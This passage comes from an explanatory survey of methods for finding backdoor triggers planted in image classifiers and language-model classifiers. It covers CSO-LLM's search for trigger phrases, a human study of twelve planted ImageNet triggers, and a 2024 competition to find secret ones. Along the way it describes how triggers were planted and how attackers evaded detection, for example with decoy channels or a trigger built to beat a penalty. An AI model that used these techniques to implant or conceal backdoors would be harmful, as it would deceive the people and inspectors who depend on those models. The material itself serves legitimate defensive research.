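A reconstructed pattern is often a coloured smudge, so the inspector has to guess what object it represents. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) automated this guess in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, for networks whose triggers were accessories such as red hats or green sunglasses.

The method first reconstructs a pattern for the target class, penalising its size and total variation. It then compares the pattern with pictures of 50 accessories from the internet and finds the position and scale at which each accessory matches it best. Finally, it pastes each accessory onto clean faces at that position and ranks the accessories by how often the network gives the target class.

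The team tested the method on 50 backdoored networks, each with a different trigger. The collection contained accessories similar to the ones the attacker had used, but not the exact ones. The method ranked an accessory of the right type and colour in its top five for 74% of networks, compared with 56% for a search that tried accessories at many positions without a reconstructed pattern. Without the total variation penalty, the method did so for 66%. When the team added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the results were 68% for the method and 38% for the search without a pattern.

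This comes much closer to identifying a trigger than a smudge does, but the inspector must already suspect accessories and have a suitable collection of them. The method may also find an accessory that works but is not the one the attacker chose. For 92% of the networks, it found an accessory that worked on more than 80% of faces, but it found the attacker's accessory for fewer networks. When the trigger was a combination of two accessories, the top-five accuracy fell to 20%.

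Detection was less convincing, because at a threshold of 80% success the method flagged half of the normal networks as well as nearly all of the backdoored ones. Raj and colleagues interpret these false alarms as accidental backdoors. They may be right, but that would not help an inspector decide which networks someone had tampered with.

### A trigger made of words

Language models pose a different problem because their input consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An optimiser cannot adjust a token slightly by following the gradient, as it can with a pixel. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion possible three-token triggers.

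Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, planted the phrase "Tell me seriously" as a trigger in language models that they used as classifiers. In one model, the phrase made the model classify negative film reviews as positive. They first ranked single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" ranked first, while "seriously" ranked 830th. As with images of bullfrogs, ordinary features of the target class hid the trigger.

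Their solution adapts the penalty that Yang and colleagues used with image classifiers. The computer minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

where z is a candidate phrase. M(z) is low if the phrase makes the model favour the target class. C(z) measures whether the phrase changes the model's internal activations in the same direction as a real change of class would. If positive reviews differ from negative ones in the direction (1, 0), a word that shifts the activations by (0.9, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.99 and gets a large penalty. A word that shifts them by (0.1, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.11.

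With λ at 50, "Effective" scored 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and dropped to 2,354th place, while "seriously" scored 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rose to second. The computer then builds longer phrases by adding tokens to the best candidates.

The team also tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a larger model that sorted questions into seven topics. When the attacker had mislabelled the altered training examples, the method recovered all 30 trigger words across ten models, while DBS, an earlier method from a TrojAI team, recovered one. The new method detected nine of these ten backdoors and identified the right target class, and it raised one false alarm among ten normal models.

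These reconstructions are unusually exact, and an inspector could read them without interpretation. However, the method is slow, taking about 23 hours for a smaller model with only two classes, and it works only when the model chooses from a fixed list of one-token answers. Reese and colleagues regard backdoors in large language models generally as an unsolved problem.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can also exploit it. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", the method detected none of the ten backdoors. However, this trigger was easier to notice, because other words of praise often set off the backdoor too, and a simple filter that removes out-of-place words from the input caught both words.

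## Twelve planted triggers in an ImageNet classifier: which methods let people find them

Casper and colleagues planted twelve triggers in a ResNet-50, including the smiley sticker that makes it label any photograph "bullfrog". They then showed 1,000 people pictures from nine methods, including four versions of feature visualisation, and asked them to identify the triggers. In the 2024 thesis *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper argues that a lack of clear criteria for judging such methods has held back progress. Planted triggers provide a criterion because the researchers know the right answers.

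### The triggers and how the team planted them

| Trigger | Works on | False label | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: smiley | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch: clownfish | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch: green star | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Patch: strawberry | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Style: jaguar fur | Any image | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Style: elephant skin | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
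| Style: jelly beans | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Style: wood grain | Ladles | Capuchin monkey | 82.0% |
| Object: fork | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Object: apple | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Object: sandwich | Any image | Mobile phone | 37.2% |
| Object: doughnut | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Each patch measured 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, about 8% of the area. The team varied its colours and position, added noise and blurred its edges, so that the network would not simply associate sharp edges with the false label. The style triggers change the whole picture. For example, a style-transfer program redraws a piggy bank with the colours and texture of jelly beans. For each patch or style trigger, the team altered one in 3,000 training images.

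For the object triggers, the team changed only labels. They used an existing object detector to find training photographs that already contained a fork, for example, and relabelled them "cicada". Each trigger affected about one in 1,500 images. These backdoors are probably the most realistic of the twelve, because ordinary networks also learn to associate forks with food or tennis balls with dogs. They are also the weakest because, as Casper explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), the detector made mistakes and objects such as forks vary in shape, angle and position.

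Four of the triggers work on only one class, because the team also put them on correctly labelled images of other classes.

### From free pixels to real photographs

The team gave all nine methods the target class. If a trigger worked on only one source class, the methods that paste something onto photographs also used that class. Each method produced 100 pictures per trigger, and the team kept the ten that best met the method's own objective.

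Five of the methods were TABOR, which reconstructs a trigger with a mask and a pattern, and four kinds of feature visualisation. Each kind visualised either the target class's logit or units inside the network, and built the image either from waves (Fourier) or with a small network that generates it (CPPN).

The sixth method makes an adversarial patch, a square of pixels optimised so that the network gives the target class to any photograph containing it. During optimisation, the computer pastes the square at random places in many photographs and penalises total variation. The method has almost no other prior, so the result can be a pattern that nobody would recognise.

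Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, had replaced the free pixels with BigGAN, a network that generates ImageNet-style pictures. The computer adjusts the generator's internal activations by an amount δ to minimise

L(C(x with G(δ) pasted on), t) + R(G(δ))

averaged over many photographs x, positions and random transformations. Here G(δ) is the generated patch, C gives the classifier's probabilities, L is the same loss for target class t as in Neural Cleanse, and R is a penalty that includes total variation. The 2023 study calls this method RFLA-Perturb.

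The 2021 paper illustrates the difference with patches that make a normal network mistake a bee for a fly. An ordinary adversarial patch consisted of fine, incoherent patterns, while the generator's patch contained coloured circles. Because of the circles, the team tried pasting a photograph of a traffic light onto a picture of a bee. This changed the network's classification from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

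Small pictures of the target class have little effect as patches. When the 2021 team pasted shrunken photographs of the target class onto other images, the classifier assigned that class an average probability of only 0.24%. A planted trigger is far more effective, so the optimisation should favour it.

RFLA-Gen, introduced in 2023, adjusts the generator's weights instead of the activations behind a single image. The retrained generator can then quickly produce any number of different patches, which look quite different from RFLA-Perturb's.

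SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings", shows people only real images. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) introduced it. It has four steps:

1. The computer makes ten synthetic patches by adjusting a generator's activations, much as in RFLA-Perturb.
2. It runs these patches and about 265,000 real images through the suspect network and records the activations in the layer before the logits.
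3. It selects the 300 real images whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch. It skips any image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely labels.
4. It pastes the 300 images onto photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the probability of the target class.

The similarity in step 3 depends on the proportions of the activations. Suppose a synthetic patch produces activations of (3, 0, 4), a photograph of a fork (2, 0, 3) and a photograph of a bowl (0, 5, 1). The fork's similarity to the patch is almost 1 and the bowl's is 0.16, so the computer selects the fork even if the patch looks like a grey smear.

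| Method | What the computer adjusts or selects | What the pictures tend to contain |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A mask and a pattern | Small, compact patterns |
| Fourier visualisation | The waves that make up an image | Large shapes before fine detail |
| CPPN visualisation | The weights of a small drawing network | Smooth shapes and blended colours |
| Adversarial patch | The pixels of a square | Almost any pattern |
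| RFLA-Perturb | Activations inside an image generator | Objects and textures like those in ImageNet |
| RFLA-Gen | The generator's weights | Objects and textures like those in ImageNet |
| SNAFUE | Which real images to show | Only what the collection contains |

The methods with strong priors may be unable to show an unusual trigger. On AXRP, Casper suggested that a generator might not be much better at revealing one than the dataset it learned from. SNAFUE is the extreme case, since it cannot show a trigger that is missing from its collection. Even when the team added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE included the right one among its ten images in only two cases.

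### The survey

The team made ten surveys, one for each of the nine methods and one that combined the pictures from all of them. Each survey went to 100 people, and nobody took more than one. In each question, people saw the pictures for one trigger and chose which of eight options they resembled. The options were images for the patches and styles, and words for the objects. The team chose wrong answers that were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. They excluded people who failed an easy attention-check question.

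Random guessing would score 12.5%. With 100 people per question, the standard error of each score is at most five percentage points. These are the average scores for each type of trigger:

| Pictures shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, target logit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
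| CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, target logit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

With every method, people identified the trigger less than half of the time on average. With pictures made by the Fourier method, the best-known way of making feature visualisations, they did no better than guessing. Other teams have also found that this method works badly on networks newer than GoogLeNet.

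CPPN pictures of the target logit did much better and had the highest average of any method for patches. With them, 97% of people identified the smiley, so in this case ordinary feature visualisation revealed the trigger more clearly than any method designed to attack the network or reconstruct a trigger. Only 12% identified it from Fourier pictures of the same logit in the same network, so the difference came from how the images were built.

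### Why no single method is enough

The four best methods often succeeded on different triggers. The table leaves out the styles:

| Trigger | CPPN, target logit | RFLA-Perturb | RFLA-Gen | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley | 97% | 62% | 71% | 34% |
| Clownfish | 75% | 93% | 10% | 67% |
| Green star | 73% | 37% | 16% | 4% |
| Strawberry | 1% | 10% | 69% | 9% |
| Fork | 83% | 98% | 1% | 71% |
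| Apple | 69% | 61% | 96% | 97% |
| Sandwich | 25% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| Doughnut | 4% | 61% | 86% | 45% |

For each of these eight triggers, at least one method led 69% or more of people to the right answer, but an inspector would not know which one. Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods together, since they have different priors and fail in ways that are hard to predict. The combined survey supports this only weakly. Its average of 49% was not significantly higher than the 47% for RFLA-Perturb. For each of the twelve triggers, the best single method scored higher than the combination, so people apparently couldn't tell which of the nine sets of pictures to believe.

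The object triggers were the easiest to identify, although they fooled the network least often. One likely reason is that apples and sandwiches are common in photographs, so a generator can draw them and a large image collection contains them. The patches that worked on only one class, the green star and the strawberry, were harder to identify than the smiley and the clownfish. Across the nine methods, the average score was 24% for the first pair and 43% for the second.

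No method worked reliably for the style triggers, even though these had attack success rates of 82% to 100%. A few scores look better than chance, such as 45% for TABOR on jelly beans and 43% for RFLA-Gen on elephant skin, but the team doubts that they reflect real success. TABOR's pictures for the style triggers looked essentially like random noise, which may have resembled the right option slightly more than the wrong ones.

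Styles may be hard to find partly because several methods search for a small patch, whereas a style changes the whole image. That can't be the full explanation, because the CPPN pictures cover the whole image and did no better. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that styles were still hard to find in a later contest, which also involved four secret triggers in the same network.

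### The fork through nine methods

The fork backdoor had the lowest attack success rate of the twelve, at 31%, but some methods made its trigger almost obvious. The options people chose from were car, fork, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, tap and stapler.

Only 1% of people identified the fork from TABOR's pictures. The Fourier pictures did little better, with 6% for inner units and 10% for the cicada logit. CPPN pictures raised the score to 39% for inner units and 83% for the cicada logit. People who saw the CPPN pictures of the cicada logit could usually tell that the network associated something like a fork with cicadas, which is what an inspector would hope to learn.

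The adversarial patches scored 90% for the fork despite their weak prior, but only 1% for the apple and 3% for the sandwich. Perhaps a few parallel stripes are enough to suggest a fork, while an apple or a sandwich is harder to recognise without a realistic shape or texture.

RFLA-Perturb scored 98%, but RFLA-Gen, which uses the same kind of generator, scored 1%. A score so far below chance means the pictures misled people. Casper said on AXRP that they showed something like a pile of spaghetti in the middle of a grey background, which had stripes like the prongs of a fork. Most people answered "bowl". Casper thought someone experienced with feature visualisation might have paid more attention to the stripes, because stripes often strongly activate units in these networks.

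With SNAFUE's real images, 71% of people reached the right answer, and 88% did in the combined survey. The combined survey included the misleading RFLA-Gen pictures, but most people evidently gave more weight to the other images.

### Why pictures of inner units helped less

To choose inner units, the team ran ordinary validation photographs through the network and doubled the activation of one unit at a time in the layer before the logits. They visualised the ten units whose doubling raised the target logit most on average.

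With CPPN pictures, the average score was 24% for these units and 37% for the target logit. The Fourier scores were both at chance, so they don't help compare the two choices. Casper and colleagues give two explanations. First, a network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many units, so no single unit's picture would show it, whereas the logit combines the evidence from all the units in the layer before it. Second, ten units produce many pictures of features that have little to do with the trigger, which distract people from any useful ones.

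The selection procedure may also have missed the relevant units. Doubling a unit's activation raises a class's logit by the activation multiplied by the unit's weight for that class. For example, if a frog-skin unit has an average activation of 0.8 on validation photographs and a weight of 0.5 for "bullfrog", doubling its activation raises the "bullfrog" logit by 0.4. A unit that responds only to the smiley might have a weight of 3, but an average activation of only 0.01 because the validation photographs contain no smiley stickers. Doubling its activation would raise the logit by 0.03, so the procedure would select the frog-skin unit instead.

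This problem should be less severe for the objects, since some ordinary photographs do contain forks and apples. The scores are consistent with that, as visualising inner units instead of the logit lowered them by 32 percentage points for patches and 12 for objects. With four triggers of each type, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some of the inner-unit runs also failed for technical reasons and produced plain grey images. The comparison is therefore good evidence against this way of choosing and visualising inner units, but a better-chosen unit or direction might still reveal more than the logit.

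### Attribution with the trigger in view

The team tested 16 attribution methods on an easier task, using images that already contained a patch trigger. They measured the correlation between each attribution map and the patch's true position over 100 images. They did this for the ResNet-50 and for VGG-19, another convolutional classifier with the same patches planted in it.

The baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network, so its map would be the same whether or not the network had a backdoor. Only occlusion consistently beat this baseline. It covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the network's output changes. Five other methods beat the edge detector on average, but only modestly.

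Occlusion succeeded on a test that suits it, since covering a compact sticker removes the whole trigger at once. The method is known to struggle with very small features, large ones, and sets of features that work together. Casper also pointed out on AXRP that someone who has images with an obvious trigger could just look at them, which may be easier and more effective than using any attribution map.

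These results favour methods that create their own inputs, but the two tests are not directly comparable because one measured how well a map matched the sticker's position and the other whether people could name the trigger.

### How far the results apply

The study involved only twelve triggers in one network, so the ranking of the better methods could change with a different selection. The multiple-choice scores are also hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people who must choose an answer may pick the right one only because the wrong ones look even less similar. For example, a vague reddish blob may be enough to choose "apple" from a list whose other options include clouds and a goat.

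In other respects, the survey may underestimate the methods. The participants were English-speaking online workers, and the survey did not explain how the pictures were made. Casper expected people who know the methods to do better, and regarded the results as probably a lower limit on what the methods can achieve. There is little evidence for or against this. When Casper informally tested colleagues and friends on a few examples, they typically got about two out of four right.

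The team tried to replace the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21% for every method, so it could not reliably identify which pictures would help people.

The benchmark also leaves out much of an inspector's work. Each method started with the right target class, whereas an inspector might have to examine all 1,000 classes. Every question was about a class with a backdoor, so the survey did not measure how often people would see a suspicious object in the picture for a normal class. The team also chose triggers that people can easily recognise, which Casper described on the podcast as a matter of convenience. An attacker would have no reason to do the same.

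Planted triggers tend to be much stronger than the faults that networks acquire in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to search for such faults in a ResNet-18 without planted triggers. For pairs of easily confused classes, 6.9% of the natural images it found changed the label to the target class in at least half of the tests. When they tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, only one of 1,000 natural images worked that often. The planted smiley changes the label of almost any photograph, so an optimiser has a far stronger association to find.

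## The 2024 competition to find four secret triggers

People in the 2023 survey chose from eight possible triggers, but someone inspecting a network would have no such list. Casper and colleagues had planted four more object triggers in the same ResNet-50 and kept them secret. From September 2023 to March 2024, they ran a competition to find the four as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

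### The two tasks and the results

The competition had two tasks, according to its web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. One was to beat the best earlier result on the twelve known triggers, which was the 49% that people scored when shown pictures from all nine methods. Entrants submitted ten pictures or pieces of text for each trigger, and 100 people took the same kind of survey as before. The winner received $4,000.

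The other task was to name the four secret triggers. Entrants knew the target classes and that the triggers were objects found in ordinary photographs. They could use any method but had only one guess per trigger, and those who guessed a trigger correctly shared $1,000.

Four entries used new or modified methods, called RFLA-Gen2, TextCAVs, FEUD and Prototype Generation. Hieu Minh Nguyen entered the second task with SNAFUE, the earlier study's search through real images. Casper and colleagues list the guesses, with wrong ones in italics here:

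| Trigger | Target class | Attack success rate | RFLA-Gen2 | TextCAVs | FEUD | Prototype Generation | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | Carrot | Carrot | *Basket* | Carrot | *Barrel* |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | *White dog* |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | Flowerpot | Potted plant | Potted plant | *Christmas tree* | *Boxing gloves* |

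RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four triggers. FEUD and Prototype Generation found three each, and SNAFUE found one.

These guesses are better evidence than the survey answers, but they came from researchers, most of whom used their own methods. The researchers could also test a guess by running photographs of the suspected object through the network.

On the known triggers, RFLA-Gen2 came first, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. Only RFLA-Gen2 beat the 49% record. FEUD averaged 45%, below the 47% that RFLA-Perturb alone scored in 2023, so three of the four entries did no better than an existing method.

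### Ordinary features that hide the trigger

Prototype Generation is the entry closest to plain feature visualisation. It adjusts pixels directly and uses only weak priors, which might help it show uncommon features. Tagade and Rumbelow's original version of the method raised the logit of a class. They dropped this objective for the competition because it tended to bring out the strong features the network had learned from ordinary photographs and hide subtler ones, such as triggers.

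They replaced it with an objective that uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions, whatever their size. A simplified example illustrates why this can help. Suppose the bullfrog logit has a weight of 2 for frog skin and 1.5 for a smiley, and the objective compares an image's activations with these weights:

| Image | Activations (frog skin, smiley) | Bullfrog logit | Cosine similarity |
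|---|---|---|---|
| Frog skin everywhere | (10, 0) | 20 | 0.8 |
| Some of each | (4, 3) | 12.5 | 1 |

Raising the logit favours the image full of frog skin, while raising the similarity favours the one that also contains a smiley.

Even with this change, ordinary features still dominated some of the pictures. Tagade and Rumbelow also used a diversity term, and they expect that catching triggers reliably would require generating more pictures at once and tuning this term carefully.

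Even so, they identified the spoon, the carrot and the chair, and their guess for the potted plant, a Christmas tree, was close. This is some of the best evidence that a method close to ordinary feature visualisation can help someone name an unknown trigger. The same method came last on the known triggers, where online workers had to interpret the pictures. Experience may explain part of the difference, but the two tasks also used different triggers.

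Two of SNAFUE's wrong guesses seem to reflect the same problem. A barrel resembles a drum, and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so the search may have found ordinary features of the target classes instead of the carrot and potted plant triggers.

A trigger can be stronger than a class's ordinary features. *Universal Soldier* (2023) describes a simple case in which the computer searched for the strongest pattern for each class, without limiting the pattern's size. For normal classes, the search tended to produce features of the class itself, but for the backdoored class it produced features of the trigger. The paper warns that networks trained on traffic signs or larger datasets may have ordinary features strong enough to produce patterns about as small as a trigger. Yang and colleagues addressed this problem by suppressing a class's ordinary features, as did Li and colleagues.

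### Redrawing a rough pattern as a clear picture

FEUD ("feature embeddings using diffusion") was developed in the TrojAI programme to make reconstructed triggers easier to interpret. Its developers reasoned that a diffusion model, which can make an image look more like a natural photograph, might pick out the meaningful parts of a rough pattern and draw them clearly.

The code published by Moore and Shriver has three stages:

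1. The computer optimises a patch of 64 × 64 pixels so that the network gives the target class. It penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and rewards contrast. It also penalises patches that resemble the target class, using five example pictures of that class.
2. A program that turns images into text describes the patch.
3. A diffusion model redraws the patch, guided by the description.

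These are some of the descriptions, with the share of people who identified each trigger in the survey:

| Trigger | Description of the patch | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | A clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Sandwich | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Green star | A green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Jelly beans (style) | A dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Strawberry | A piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
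| Apple | A blue and green object in someone's hands | 3% |

People scored an average of 59% on the four patch triggers, 63% on the four known object triggers and 12.5% on the four style triggers, where random guessing would also give 12.5%. The developers had designed the method mainly for patches.

According to Casper and colleagues, FEUD produced the most realistic pictures of any entry. But if the description is wrong, the diffusion model may draw a convincing picture of something other than the trigger. This may have happened with the apple, although the original patch may also have been poor.

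### Searching with words instead of pictures

TextCAVs produces a ranked list of words instead of images. A word ranks higher the more strongly the thing it names would raise a class's logit. The method builds on concept activation vectors, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced. To find the vector for "striped", for example, a researcher runs photographs of striped objects and random photographs through the network and trains a simple classifier to tell their activations apart. The vector is the direction that best separates the two groups.

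Collecting photographs for every concept would be slow, and an inspector who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know which ones to collect. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) use CLIP instead, because it represents text and images in the same space. They train a conversion, h, a simple layer of weights that turns CLIP's activations for an image into the suspect network's activations for the same image. A second conversion, g, does the reverse.

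The suspect network can't process text, so there are no correct activations with which to compare a converted word. The training therefore also requires that a word converted with h and then back with g ends up close to where it started. Once trained, h can turn any word into a direction in the suspect network:

v = h(CLIP's activations for the word)

The effect of the word on a class is

S = w · v

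where w is the list of weights that connect the last layer before the logits to that class. Because this calculation involves no image, testing another word takes very little time.

The highest-scoring words usually describe the class itself. For "bullfrog" in a normal ResNet-50, they included "green frog", "western toad" and "snapping turtle". To find the triggers, Nicolson calculated the scores for the suspect network and a normal one trained on ImageNet, then ranked the words by the difference.

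For example, the scores for "drum" might be:

| Word | Suspect network | Normal network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drumstick | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Cymbal | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Carrot | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The suspect network's scores alone would put "carrot" last, but the difference puts it first.

The method can only find a trigger that is on the list of words. Nicolson had a language model suggest words related to each ImageNet class, which is a sensible way to find common objects but might miss an unusual sticker or pattern. Unlike a picture, a word doesn't reveal the trigger's colour, size or position.

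Nicolson and colleagues later tested the method on chest X-rays. They removed from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no tube, pacemaker or other support device, so that a network could use the devices as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from medical reports by their effect on the "collapsed lung" score. Support devices were mentioned in 44 of the top 50 sentences, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data.

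The 13 show why the comparison is useful, since an inspector with only one network's list could not tell whether a few sentences about tubes were unusual. However, the shortcut was extreme, because every training example of a collapsed lung included a device.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean network

The winning entry, RFLA-Gen2, modifies RFLA-Gen, which retrains an image generator to produce patches that make the network predict the target label. The team, from UNIST in South Korea, added a penalty for patches that resemble the target class. They also compared the suspect network's predictions with those of a benign network, because a backdoor can cause side effects.

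If a network has been trained to label photographs containing spoons as "lawn mower", it may also confuse lawn mowers with ladles and spatulas, which look like spoons. A normal network would not make these mistakes. When the generator produces a possible trigger, the team can check whether the suspect network assigns it to one of the newly confused classes. A patch that looks like a ladle would pass this check, but a patch of grass that also produces the label "lawn mower" probably would not.

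Both entries that found all four secret triggers therefore used a clean reference model. This suggests that comparing against a clean model may help, but FEUD and Prototype Generation each missed only one trigger without doing so. UNIST (2024) attributed its team's win to carefully adjusting the method's settings. Nobody ran RFLA-Gen2 with and without the comparison, so it is unknown how much the comparison contributed.

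The reference models were also unusually suitable, because the suspect network had been pretrained on ImageNet and normal ImageNet networks are publicly available. Someone who buys a network with its own set of classes may have no comparable reference models. TextCAVs may work with less similar ones, since it compares scores for words and each network can have its own conversion from CLIP.

A later contest gave every entrant a reference model. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe a 2025 competition organised with the European Space Agency, in which 217 teams tried to reconstruct triggers in 45 networks that forecast spacecraft measurements. All 45 were retrained versions of the same clean network. Each trigger was a short pattern that made the network repeat the pattern in its forecast:

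suspect's forecast(X + T) ≈ clean forecast(X) + T

where X is the recent measurements and T is the trigger. The clean network lets a computer separate the change caused by a candidate trigger from the normal forecast.

This setup matches a security check on an updated network when the previous version is known to be safe. The organisers also told entrants the trigger's length and that the network would repeat it, which made the search easier. They scored the reconstructions by numerical error, so nobody had to recognise an object in them.

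Identifying triggers has attracted less research than detecting backdoors. Kotowski and colleagues report that 18 teams entered the detection track of a 2022 competition on image classifiers, but only five entered the track that involved finding the target class and the trigger's position.

### Triggers that change the whole image

The organisers had hoped for progress on style triggers and invited methods suited to them in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*. After the competition, Casper and colleagues concluded that people could find each patch and object trigger with the help of at least one method, but style triggers remained hard to find. They suggest that current methods may be unable to show a style clearly, or that online workers may be unable to recognise one even from a good picture.

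The winning team continued to work on the problem later in 2024, this time using an image generator combined with style-transfer networks (Yun, Jung and colleagues, 2024, *Style Trigger Visualization via GAN and Style Transfer Networks for Robust AI*).

A trigger that covers the whole image causes a further problem for an inspector who doesn't know the target class. *InverTune* (2025) describes a defence for models like CLIP that first optimises a small patch and takes the class the model most often assigns to the patched images as the likely target. It then reconstructs the trigger for that class. The paper reports that the reconstruction can handle whole-image changes as well as patches.

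*GARD* (2026) tested the first step on a model with a backdoor for "banana". When the trigger was a small patch, the defence correctly identified "banana", which made up 76% of the predictions. When the trigger was a pattern spread over the whole image, which had an attack success rate of 94%, the defence identified "screen", with 73% of the predictions. The predictions were about as consistent as before, so an inspector would have had no obvious reason to doubt the result and would have gone on to reconstruct a trigger for the wrong class.

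## Searching for the trigger's representation inside the network

Most of the methods described so far start from a class and search for an input that produces it. They can fail if the inspector picks the wrong class, or if the ordinary features of the right class hide the trigger. The inspector could instead look inside the network for whatever represents the trigger and visualise that. This would be simplest if one unit responded only to the smiley sticker.

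### Neurons that stay quiet on clean images

The earliest evidence was encouraging. In 2017, Gu and colleagues found neurons near the end of their traffic-sign network that were active only when the sticker was present. The first layer had no dedicated filters for the sticker, which they suggest is partly because signs, and therefore stickers, appear at many sizes and angles. The network may build its detector over several layers, in which case an inspector should visualise deeper units.

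In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used this observation to disable backdoors without knowing the trigger. They ran clean inputs through a backdoored network and recorded the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. They then removed channels one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%.

| Network | Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after |
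|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | A noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | A Post-it note | 98% | 35% |

The traffic-sign attack counted any wrong label as a success, which partly explains the 35%.

An inspector could visualise the quiet channels instead of removing them, starting with the quietest. Casper and colleagues instead chose inner units by doubling their activations on ordinary photographs, which favours units that are already active. The inspector would have many channels to visualise, because the backdoors kept working until 68% to 82% of the channels were removed, which would be about 174 to 210 channels in a layer of 256. Many of these responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs.

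An attacker who controls the training can also defeat this search. Liu and colleagues removed the quiet channels, trained the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then put the quiet channels back as decoys. Clean and triggered inputs now activated the same channels. Removing enough channels still disabled the backdoor in the face network, but by then accuracy on clean faces was below 23%. They also point out that a backdoor could work by suppressing neurons that are normally active. A picture of such a neuron would show an ordinary feature, not the trigger.

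A trigger can involve several neurons even without such precautions. *FaceHack* (2020) used facial expressions, such as a smile or arched eyebrows, as triggers for face recognisers. Each trigger strongly activated several neurons in the layer before the output. The paper concludes that ABS, which looks for a single responsible neuron, would miss these backdoors.

Wang and colleagues developed FeatureRE, a method that searches for the group of neurons a backdoor depends on without knowing the trigger. They based it on tests of six kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 networks, where they used known triggers to identify the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor. When they reversed the sign of the activations in the groups that FeatureRE found, the average attack success rate fell to 0.26%, so the groups were important to the backdoors. Looking for a group of neurons is therefore probably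 better than looking for a single one.

### A direction computed from a known trigger

A direction can represent such a group as a single list of numbers. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked for one in vision transformers that classify images by dividing them into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. These networks keep a list of activations, called a token, for each patch and update it in every layer. They base their prediction on an additional class token, which gathers information from the patches.

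To compute the direction for a layer, the team took clean images x, made a copy xₜ of each with the trigger added, and averaged the differences in activations:

r = average of [f(xₜ) − f(x)]

Suppose a photograph of a bus produces activations of (4, 1) without the smiley sticker and (5, 3) with it, while a photograph of a cat produces (0, 2) and (1, 6). The differences are (1, 2) and (1, 4), and their average, (1, 3), is the direction. Subtracting removes most of the activation due to the bus and the cat, which leaves the effect of the sticker.

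This calculation alone doesn't establish that the network uses the direction. The team therefore changed the network's activations and weights and measured the effect on its predictions. The averages below are for 33 networks whose backdoors originally worked at least 90% of the time:

| Change | What the team measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to clean images | Share assigned to the target class | – | 93.7% |
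| Subtract it from triggered images | Share given the correct label | 2.1% | 53.8% |
| Remove it from the weights | Attack success rate | 97.7% | 6.7% |

The first two rows are for changes to all tokens. Changing only the class token had weaker effects, of 67.6% and 21.3%.

To remove the direction from the weights, the team scaled r to length 1 and replaced each relevant block of weights W with

W′ = W − r rᵀW

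This prevents the layer from adding anything along r. For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would add (2, 1) to a token, the part along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r.

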